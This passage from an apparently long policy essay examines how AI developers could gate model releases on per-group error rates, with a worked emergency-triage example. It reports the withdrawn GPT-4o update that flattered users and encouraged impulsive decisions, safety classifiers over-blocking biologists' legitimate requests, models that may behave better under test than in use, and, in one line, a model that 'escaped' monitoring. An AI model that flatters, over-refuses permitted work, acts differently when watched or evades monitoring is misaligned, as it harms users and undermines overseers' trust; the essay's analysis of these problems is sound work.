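None of these comparisons is a pass mark, and there is no public sign that any of the results delayed a release.

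The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering got 89% of the questions right on average across the test's 14 languages, but its error rate in Yoruba was 19%, about twice the 9% in Spanish. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro combines languages other than English into one multilingual safety result, so it can't show gaps between those languages.

The Opus 5.5 results come from the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which describes them in words. Anthropic compares each model with the one before, which resembles the rule that no group should be worse off, but it doesn't treat the comparison as binding. It released Opus 5.5 even though the model did worse than Opus 5 on requests about surveillance and influence operations in conversations of several turns. The company also released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, although the summary of their *System Card*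 (2026) describes results on Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias as "mixed" compared with the previous model.

A new model can also be "comparable" to an older one that performs poorly. Opus 4.5 failed about one in seven of Anthropic's longer self-harm conversations, and a successor with comparable results would fail about as many.

Political balance has some of the clearest published figures. In November 2025, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political viewpoints, such as an essay for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated 94% of the pairs even-handedly, and the other models' scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method would work just as well for other groups. For example, a tester could ask medical questions in both formal English and dialect, and count how often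 the two answers were equally good.

The bias tests in system cards measure only whether a model stereotypes the people described in a question. The best-known set, BBQ, includes questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, without enough information to tell. A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype about age. But a model could get every BBQ question right and still give older users worse answers.

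### A release that Anthropic did split by group

One kind of uneven error has changed how Anthropic releases its models. The company runs classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests about biology and cybersecurity. They also block some harmless requests, and these false positives mostly affect people who work in those fields. Suppose biologists send one message in 1,000, and the classifiers wrongly block 20% of their messages and nobody else's. The overall false positive rate would be 0.02%, even though biologists could hardly use the model.

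Anthropic releases the same model in two versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has similar programmes for vetted security experts and life scientists.

Letting users apply for a different version of the model works for biologists because they know the model works poorly for them, can prove who they are, and have employers who will fill in the forms. A person in a mental health crisis can't be expected to apply for a different version of a chatbot.

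### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers can also give average scores more weight than a specific warning. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published that May, the changes in the update together weakened the training signal that had kept the model from flattering people. One of those changes was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

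The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so they had no measurement to support their impression. OpenAI launched the update based on the positive results.

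OpenAI finished rolling out the new version on April 25. The version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and said launching it had been a mistake.

This case shows how a model could fail one subgroup more than others, though OpenAI didn't publish results by group that would show whether this one did. An overly agreeable chatbot does little harm to most people, and many enjoy it, but it may seriously harm someone with delusions. By OpenAI's later estimate, a comparison test with 10,000 typical users would include about seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and their ratings would have almost no effect on the average. They might even rate the agreeable version highly.

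OpenAI said it would start treating behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the problems were hard to quantify and comparison tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early. In October 2025, it expanded its standard tests for new models to cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

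This is the clearest commitment by any of the three developers to block a release for something short of a catastrophe. But it depends on judgement, because OpenAI hasn't said how bad a result would have to be, or whether a serious problem in a small group would be enough.

### The EU's code of practice and AI Act

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept from their most capable models. They define measurable tiers of risk, add a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

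Signatories to the code must assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists in its governance framework. They must also look for others, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health and to non-discrimination. A developer could therefore treat a severe failure in one group as a systemic risk and set a limit for it, if the failure were large enough to affect society at scale. But the code doesn't require such a limit or suggest a number, and OpenAI's framework currently covers only the four risks.

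One of the code's procedures would work well for subgroups. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. For a triage model, one such condition could be a rise in the share of users who write in a language the developer had barely tested.

The AI Act itself contains more rules on bias, but mainly for systems with a specific high-risk purpose, such as hiring or emergency triage. The provider of such a system must examine its data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

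The Act's basic duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and are mostly about documentation. They include recording any methods used to detect bias in the training data and telling businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do. The Act puts most of the responsibility for subgroups on whoever chooses the use, so a company that turns a general-purpose model into an emergency triage tool must generally examine that tool for bias itself.

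### US federal policy

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would research harmful bias and discuss fairness in their public reports on major new models. They did not commit to a minimum fairness score for release.

The Trump administration has been more concerned about developers who adjust a model's output to make groups look equal. In a July 2025 executive order, it told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it criticised the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in outputs. In a December 2025 order, it objected to a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, saying the law might force models to give false answers to avoid affecting groups differently.

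That objection is somewhat persuasive against rules that require equal outputs when base rates differ, but it is weak against a limit on missed emergencies in each group, because a developer can meet that limit by making the model more accurate.

### Leaving subgroups to the businesses that deploy the model

A developer can reasonably argue that the deployer, the business using the model, should test it on subgroups. A hospital knows who its patients are, what counts as an emergency, and whether a nurse will check the answers, none of which the developer knows when it releases the model. The hospital's product may also behave differently from the underlying model, which is why the FDA is considering tests of the finished product.

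Another problem is the number of error rates to measure, which is 1,000 for 50 uses and 20 groups. By the rule of three, showing that each rate is below about 1% takes at least 300 cases, or 300,000 in all. Blocking a whole release because the model fails one group in one use would also keep it from everyone who would use it for something else.

Developers' terms of use reflect this division of labour. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, employment and housing without human review. But a reviewer who sees only the messages a model flags won't find the emergencies it missed.

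The argument also doesn't apply to the developers' own chatbots. When someone asks ChatGPT about chest pain, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and there is no hospital to run the tests. OpenAI chooses the instructions and safeguards and can see which languages people write in. Uneven error rates may do the most damage here because so many people use ChatGPT.

Even when there is a separate deployer, it often can't fix the problems it finds. A clinic that discovers its model performs poorly in Swahili can send Swahili speakers to a nurse or buy another model, but it usually can't retrain the one it has. Small deployers may not discover the problem at all. A clinic that sees five emergencies a month from Swahili speakers would need five years to collect 300 cases. The developer could run one large test and share the results with every customer.

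When developers leave testing to each customer, the same failure can also recur across customers. If a thousand clinics use one model, patients whose words it misinterprets can't avoid the problem by changing clinics, much like the applicants whom several employers rejected based on the same game results. A single clinic can't see that pattern, but the developer might.

Cost is a weaker excuse for not testing subgroups than it first appears. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, and that the company made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models after one of them escaped. Testing 300,000 cases would be expensive mainly because experts have to write or judge them, but a developer wouldn't need to cover all 1,000 combinations. Weakness in a language or dialect is likely to affect many uses, so the developer is well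 placed to test for it. A deployer is better placed to test for problems that arise from its own patients, instructions and cut-offs.

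## A release gate for frontier models that takes subgroups into account

Published proposals contain most of the parts a developer would need to add a subgroup limit to a release gate, but nobody seems to have put them together.

### Published proposals

Microsoft (2022) came closest with the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard*, a set of rules for its own product teams. A team had to identify demographic groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of traits. It then set a target for the largest acceptable gap between groups and, if it wished, a minimum level of performance for all of them. A team that missed a target had to reconsider the system's design and training data, and document any factor that justified the remaining gap, such as background noise in speech recognition. It also had to tell customers which groups might get worse service. The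 rules follow the steps Microsoft had taken to improve its speech-to-text software.

This was almost a release gate, but the fairness rules let a team release a product that still missed its targets, as long as the team published the shortfall. Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes separate chapters for developers and deployers, and different requirements for models, platforms and applications.

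In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for "go/no-go" decisions. Elsewhere, it suggests measuring performance across demographic groups. But it doesn't connect the two, and harmful bias is not among the risks it lists for the go/no-go thresholds.

Two recent papers on testing language-model systems reject averaging scores across different aspects of quality. Under *MERCI Cards* (2026), a team may release a system only if it meets a threshold on every dimension of quality, and each threshold is "a number somebody has to defend". *RAGWarrant* (2026) also forbids using a good score on one criterion to offset a failure on another. Neither paper applies this rule to groups of people, but doing so would set a limit for each subgroup.

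*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that limits the error rate within each group of questions. The method lets a model decline a question when it is unsure, with a separate cut-off for each group. With one cut-off for all questions, a group's error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. With separate cut-offs, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one exam, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer of the questions. On a harder exam, one of these two models declined every question. The groups were subjects and levels of difficulty, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for groups of people.

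### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below combines these proposals with methods from employment law, device review and fairness theory. The combination is inferred from that work, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **List the foreseeable uses and the most severe error in each.** This takes the place of the intended use in medical device review.
2. **Fix the groups, the limits and the number of test cases before testing.** Clinical trials do the same.
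3. **For severe errors, require every group's confidence bound to be under a subgroup limit.** The limit comes from fairness theory (the minimum rate constraints of Mittelstadt and colleagues), and the burden of proof comes from drug and device regulation. A group with too few cases is unresolved, which doesn't count as a pass.
4. **For lesser errors, let a disparity trigger an inquiry.** This is how US agencies have used the four-fifths rule, though a gate should also check whether the gap could be due to chance.
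5. **In an inquiry, or after a failed test, ask for the cause, a justification and a search for a better version.** The last two come from the second and third steps of a claim under Title VII. The developer does the searching, as Black, Koepke and colleagues recommend.
6. **Choose between release, release with limits on use, staged release and delay.** Device regulators already make this kind of choice. A version that fails the subgroup limit may still replace a worse one for a fixed period, if it is better for every group.
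7. **Monitor each group separately, with a stated trigger for withdrawal.** NIST suggests criteria for switching a system off, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) would compel developers to restrict, suspend or retire a harmful model.

The rule for small groups is stricter than the one in *RISED*, which reports results for groups of fewer than 30 patients but excludes them from the verdict. Excluding them avoids unreliable verdicts, but it also lets a model pass with no real evidence about those patients.

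The developer could write up the result as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case states the objectives, the argument that the system meets them, the evidence, and the scope in which these hold. For a subgroup limit, the scope would name the use, the groups and the languages tested. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) judged a case covering every risk of a frontier model infeasible at the time, and offered a template only for cyberattacks. A developer could similarly limit a case to missed emergencies.

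### The emergency-message model

Suppose the triage service from earlier sections receives 100,000 emergencies a year, 10,000 of them from group B. Group B's members write in one particular language, so software can usually recognise their messages. The version in use misses 1.5% of group A's emergencies and 12% of group B's. The developer wants to replace it with X, whose true miss rates are 1% and 11%, though the developer can only estimate them.

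The service tells patients how soon they need care, and it also answers questions about appointments. The severe error is telling someone with an emergency to wait. A false alarm is a lesser error, because it costs the patient a trip and takes up staff time. The developer decides that no group's miss rate may exceed 5%, and that a gap of more than 3 percentage points in false alarms will trigger an inquiry. (These limits are invented. Real ones would need a defence based on what patients would otherwise get.)

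The number of test cases depends heavily on how far a version is below the limit:

| True miss rate in a group | Emergencies needed for an 80% chance of showing it is under 5% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 125 |
| 2% | 235 |
| 3% | 600 |
| 4% | 2,800 |

No version can pass with fewer than 59 emergencies from a group, even if it catches them all.

The developer starts with 500 emergencies from each group. If 8% of messages describe an emergency, finding 500 in group B means reading about 6,250 of that group's messages. X misses 5 of group A's emergencies, which puts the upper confidence bound on its miss rate at 2.1%. It misses 55 of group B's, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 14%, so X fails.

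An inquiry finds that the training data contained little text in group B's language. The developer then searches its saved versions and finds Y, whose true miss rates are 2% for group A and 4% for group B. On 500 new emergencies from each group, Y misses 10 from group A and 20 from group B. The bound for group B is 5.8%, so the result is inconclusive. That isn't surprising, because a version with a true rate of 4% would pass a test this size only about one time in five.

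The developer could now do any of the following:

| Choice | Missed per year in group A | Missed per year in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the version in use | 1,350 | 1,200 | 2,550 |
| X for everyone | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Y for everyone | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 |
| X for group A, version in use for group B | 900 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| X for group A, Y for group B | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |

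Using both new versions is clearly best if software can tell the messages apart. If the software sent a fifth of group B's messages to X by mistake, group B's miss rate would rise to 5.4%, above the limit. The developer therefore has to test the sorting and both versions together.

Y still hasn't shown that it meets the limit for group B, so a staged release makes sense. X handles group A's messages. Y handles group B's, but a clinician reads every one of them, about 2,400 a week, before the patient gets an answer. This protects patients and also produces the missing evidence. In 15 weeks the clinicians will have found about 2,900 emergencies, and Y passes if it misses no more than 120 of the first 2,800. (A second test gives a version that is exactly at the limit nearly a 10% chance of passing one of the two, instead of 5%, so a strict plan would demand more confidence in each.)

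Replacing the clinicians with an AI judge would be cheaper but risky. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, found that AI judges' reliability varied greatly with the model and the subject. Their scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.62 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer would have to compare the judge with clinicians on each group's messages before relying on it.

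Y also triggers an inquiry into false alarms. Suppose X wrongly flags 12% of non-urgent messages in both groups, while Y wrongly flags 18% of group B's. About 550 non-urgent messages from each group are enough to detect this gap reliably. Compared with X, Y would cause 6,900 more false alarms a year in group B and catch 700 more emergencies, or about ten extra false alarms for each extra emergency. That probably justifies the false alarms, provided that emergency rooms can cope and no other version does as well with fewer.

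After full release, clinicians keep reading a random quarter of group B's messages, which includes about 500 emergencies every ten weeks. If Y misses more than 25 of the 500, clinicians go back to reading all of group B's messages. If it misses 34 or more, the developer withdraws Y from group B, and clinicians answer the group's messages themselves. A version with a true miss rate of 4% would almost never miss 34 or more by chance, but if the rate rose to 8%, it would do so about six times in seven.

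Suppose the search had found nothing better than X and no clinicians were available. X fails the limit, but keeping the old version would be worse for both groups. The developer should be allowed to replace the old version with X, with a deadline for producing a version that passes. The developer shouldn't be allowed to offer X to new clinics on the same terms, because their patients may have a nurse who misses far fewer emergencies than X.

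### One decision, one intended use, or neither

The triage service is an easy case because it has a main task and a severe error that clinicians can count. A hiring tool also makes one kind of decision, and a medical device has one intended use, but a general-purpose model is not limited to one kind of decision or one intended use.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that general fairness is unattainable for language models because they have so many uses. Criteria such as equal error rates apply to a particular population, and it's unclear what population a model used for almost everything should be tested on. Different uses can also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want a model to ignore a customer's gender, but a doctor may need it to take a patient's sex or pregnancy into account.

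Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument, despite the title, isn't a mathematical proof. It is a convincing case against certifying a model as fair in general, but it doesn't rule out a narrow claim about one use, like the limit on missed emergencies. Anthis and colleagues recommend tests for specific contexts, and they want developers to share information about how people actually use their models. That information would also help developers update the list of uses as people find ones that nobody foresaw.

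Anthis and colleagues also point out that fairness doesn't carry over when developers combine models. Suppose a translation model garbles 3% of group B's emergencies so badly that the triage model misses them, and the triage model misses 3% of the rest. Each model meets a 5% limit, but together they miss 5.9% of group B's emergencies.

Policy groups disagree about whether a gate should apply to models, applications or both. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts on how the FDA's methods might apply to AI, wants regulators to approve the underlying model and, for high-risk uses, the application too. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* considers the FDA's approach best suited to applications. It warns that it may be intractable to identify every possible harm of an underlying model in advance.

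For subgroup errors, the AI Now Institute has the better argument about where to make the final decision, because the severity of an error depends on the use. But the developer should first test the underlying model for weaknesses that affect many uses, such as poor understanding of a language, and give deployers the results.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) identifies other conditions that make drug approval work. A drug is a definite molecule, whereas a business can modify an AI model after release. Regulators also know most of the ways a drug can cause harm, but AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. The second difference matters less here, because a missed heart attack is a known harm that testers can count. The first is a problem, because it means that the results of a subgroup test apply only to the version and settings tested.

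Limits on use also work less well for a chatbot than for a device. A hospital can keep an X-ray device away from mobile scanners, but a chatbot's developer can't stop people from asking about chest pain in a language the chatbot handles badly. The developer can make the chatbot more cautious in that language, for example by having it recommend emergency care whenever a message might describe an emergency. This would cause more false alarms, which the gate should count too.

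A message shows its language and script, but usually not its writer's race, income or disability. To measure error rates for groups defined by such traits, testers can recruit volunteers who describe themselves and write their own messages. After release, the developer could ask a sample of users for the same information. If software can't tell two groups apart, the developer can't easily route them to different versions of the model, so it has to fix any gap between them in the model itself.

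### Delay harms patients too

In the triage example, every three months of delay in replacing the old version with X for group A and Y for group B leads to about 310 more missed emergencies, 200 of them in group B. A gate meant to protect group B could therefore seriously harm that group.

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) argue that developers can sometimes avoid this by releasing a tool only for the groups it serves well. Their main example is a University of Cambridge model that predicts the outcomes of breast cancer treatments. Its developers used data from almost a million women and left out men, who have about one case for every hundred in women. Waiting for enough data on men would have denied women a useful tool, and including men without enough data could have given them bad advice.

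They are more cautious about a hypothetical melanoma app that works only on light skin, because people with dark skin have historically suffered injustice in medicine. They would still accept releasing it only for people with light skin if it would do people with dark skin more harm than good, provided that those patients get other help and researchers urgently gather more data. If the app would benefit people with dark skin overall, despite being less accurate for them, they think it should be available to everyone, with accurate information about how well it works for each group.

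Vandersluis and Savulescu are right that the alternative to release matters, so the procedure lets a version that fails the limit temporarily replace a worse one. But they admit that selective release could weaken a company's incentive to serve everyone, since it could sell a product that works for the majority and make a vague promise about the rest. They therefore want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan to end it.

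Regulators would need to enforce such a deadline. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies. In a staged release, permission to serve more people should therefore expire unless the developer produces the evidence.

Selective release also requires a way to tell the groups apart. When nobody can do this, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying release until the tool works reasonably well for the underrepresented groups. That is too strict if the tool would replace something worse for those groups, as X would.

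Developers should also measure how often a gate wrongly holds back a good model. *RAGWarrant* lists this as a priority for future work. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*'s experiments, stricter rules let fewer unsafe versions through at every sample size, but they also raised more false alarms and slowed releases.

### Gaming the limit

A developer under pressure to meet a fixed limit could train the model on the test questions, pick easy cases, repeat the test until the model passes, or have the model decline difficult messages. An outside body could prevent much of this by holding the test set, replacing it regularly and recording every attempt. It should also count a refusal as a missed emergency unless someone else answers the patient.

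A subtler trick is to redefine the groups. If the developer merged group B with 20,000 of group A's emergencies, X's miss rate in the combined group would be 4.3%, and X would appear to meet the limit. This is another reason to fix the groups in advance.

Some gaming may be unintentional. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training can produce models that behave better in tests than in real use. Comparing how often the model misses emergencies in tests and in real messages, for each group, would reveal this, but only after some people had used the model.

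Even if no developer gamed it, a limit would be imperfect, because it gives a developer little reason to lower a group's miss rate from 4.9% to 2%. Requiring the search for better versions even when every group passes would partly make up for this. The search could then be smaller, since it would aim to find improvements that take little effort.

### Legal objections

The procedure requires only that developers measure errors by group, which is legally different from treating people differently by group. A developer can often fix a group's high miss rate by adding training data or choosing a more accurate model, and then apply the same model to everyone, which complies with the ban on separate cut-offs in hiring.

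In its opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel casts doubt even on neutral fixes if their purpose is to alter the racial balance of results. A limit on missed emergencies is easier to defend than a rule about equal results, because its purpose is to prevent an error and it protects every group, including the majority, though a court might not agree. In its 2022 standard, Microsoft told product teams to consult a lawyer about how to close a gap, which is sensible advice for any developer.

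Handling a group's messages differently carries more legal risk. Sending messages in one language to a model version that understands it better seems easy to justify, but sorting messages by the user's race would be much harder to justify. Vandersluis and Savulescu note that the law in many places may favour giving everyone the same tool, even when this delays the tool for everyone or harms the people it serves badly.

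*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects to government approval of any kind. It argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance, and it criticises the demand that a model be "proven safe" before release. The constitutional argument applies only to a government veto, not to a gate that a developer adopts voluntarily or a hospital writes into a contract. A subgroup limit also requires much less than proof of safety, since it concerns one error in one use.

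### Who chooses the groups

Choosing which groups to test is a political decision that can't be made with statistics. Because every added group makes the test more expensive and harder to pass, any workable list will leave someone out. Speakers of a small language may object that a developer tested a larger one instead, and they may have a good case.

Using only the average is still a choice about which groups to prioritise, because it favours the largest ones. A developer can at least make that choice openly by publishing its reasons for including or excluding a group, such as the severity of the likely harm, evidence of poor performance or the lack of a good alternative. NIST suggests identifying affected groups by talking directly with the communities concerned. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests panels or juries of members of the public, which could also help to set the limits.

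Some groups will be too small to test, whatever choices the developer makes. DermAssist, an app that Google released in Europe in 2021, is a real case similar to the melanoma example. According to Vandersluis and Savulescu, researchers had validated the underlying model on 4,146 cases, one of them from a patient with the darkest type of skin. Google said it had gathered more data before the launch. Under the procedure, a developer with only one case from a group would have to report that group as unresolved, and then find more cases or arrange for a doctor to check the results.
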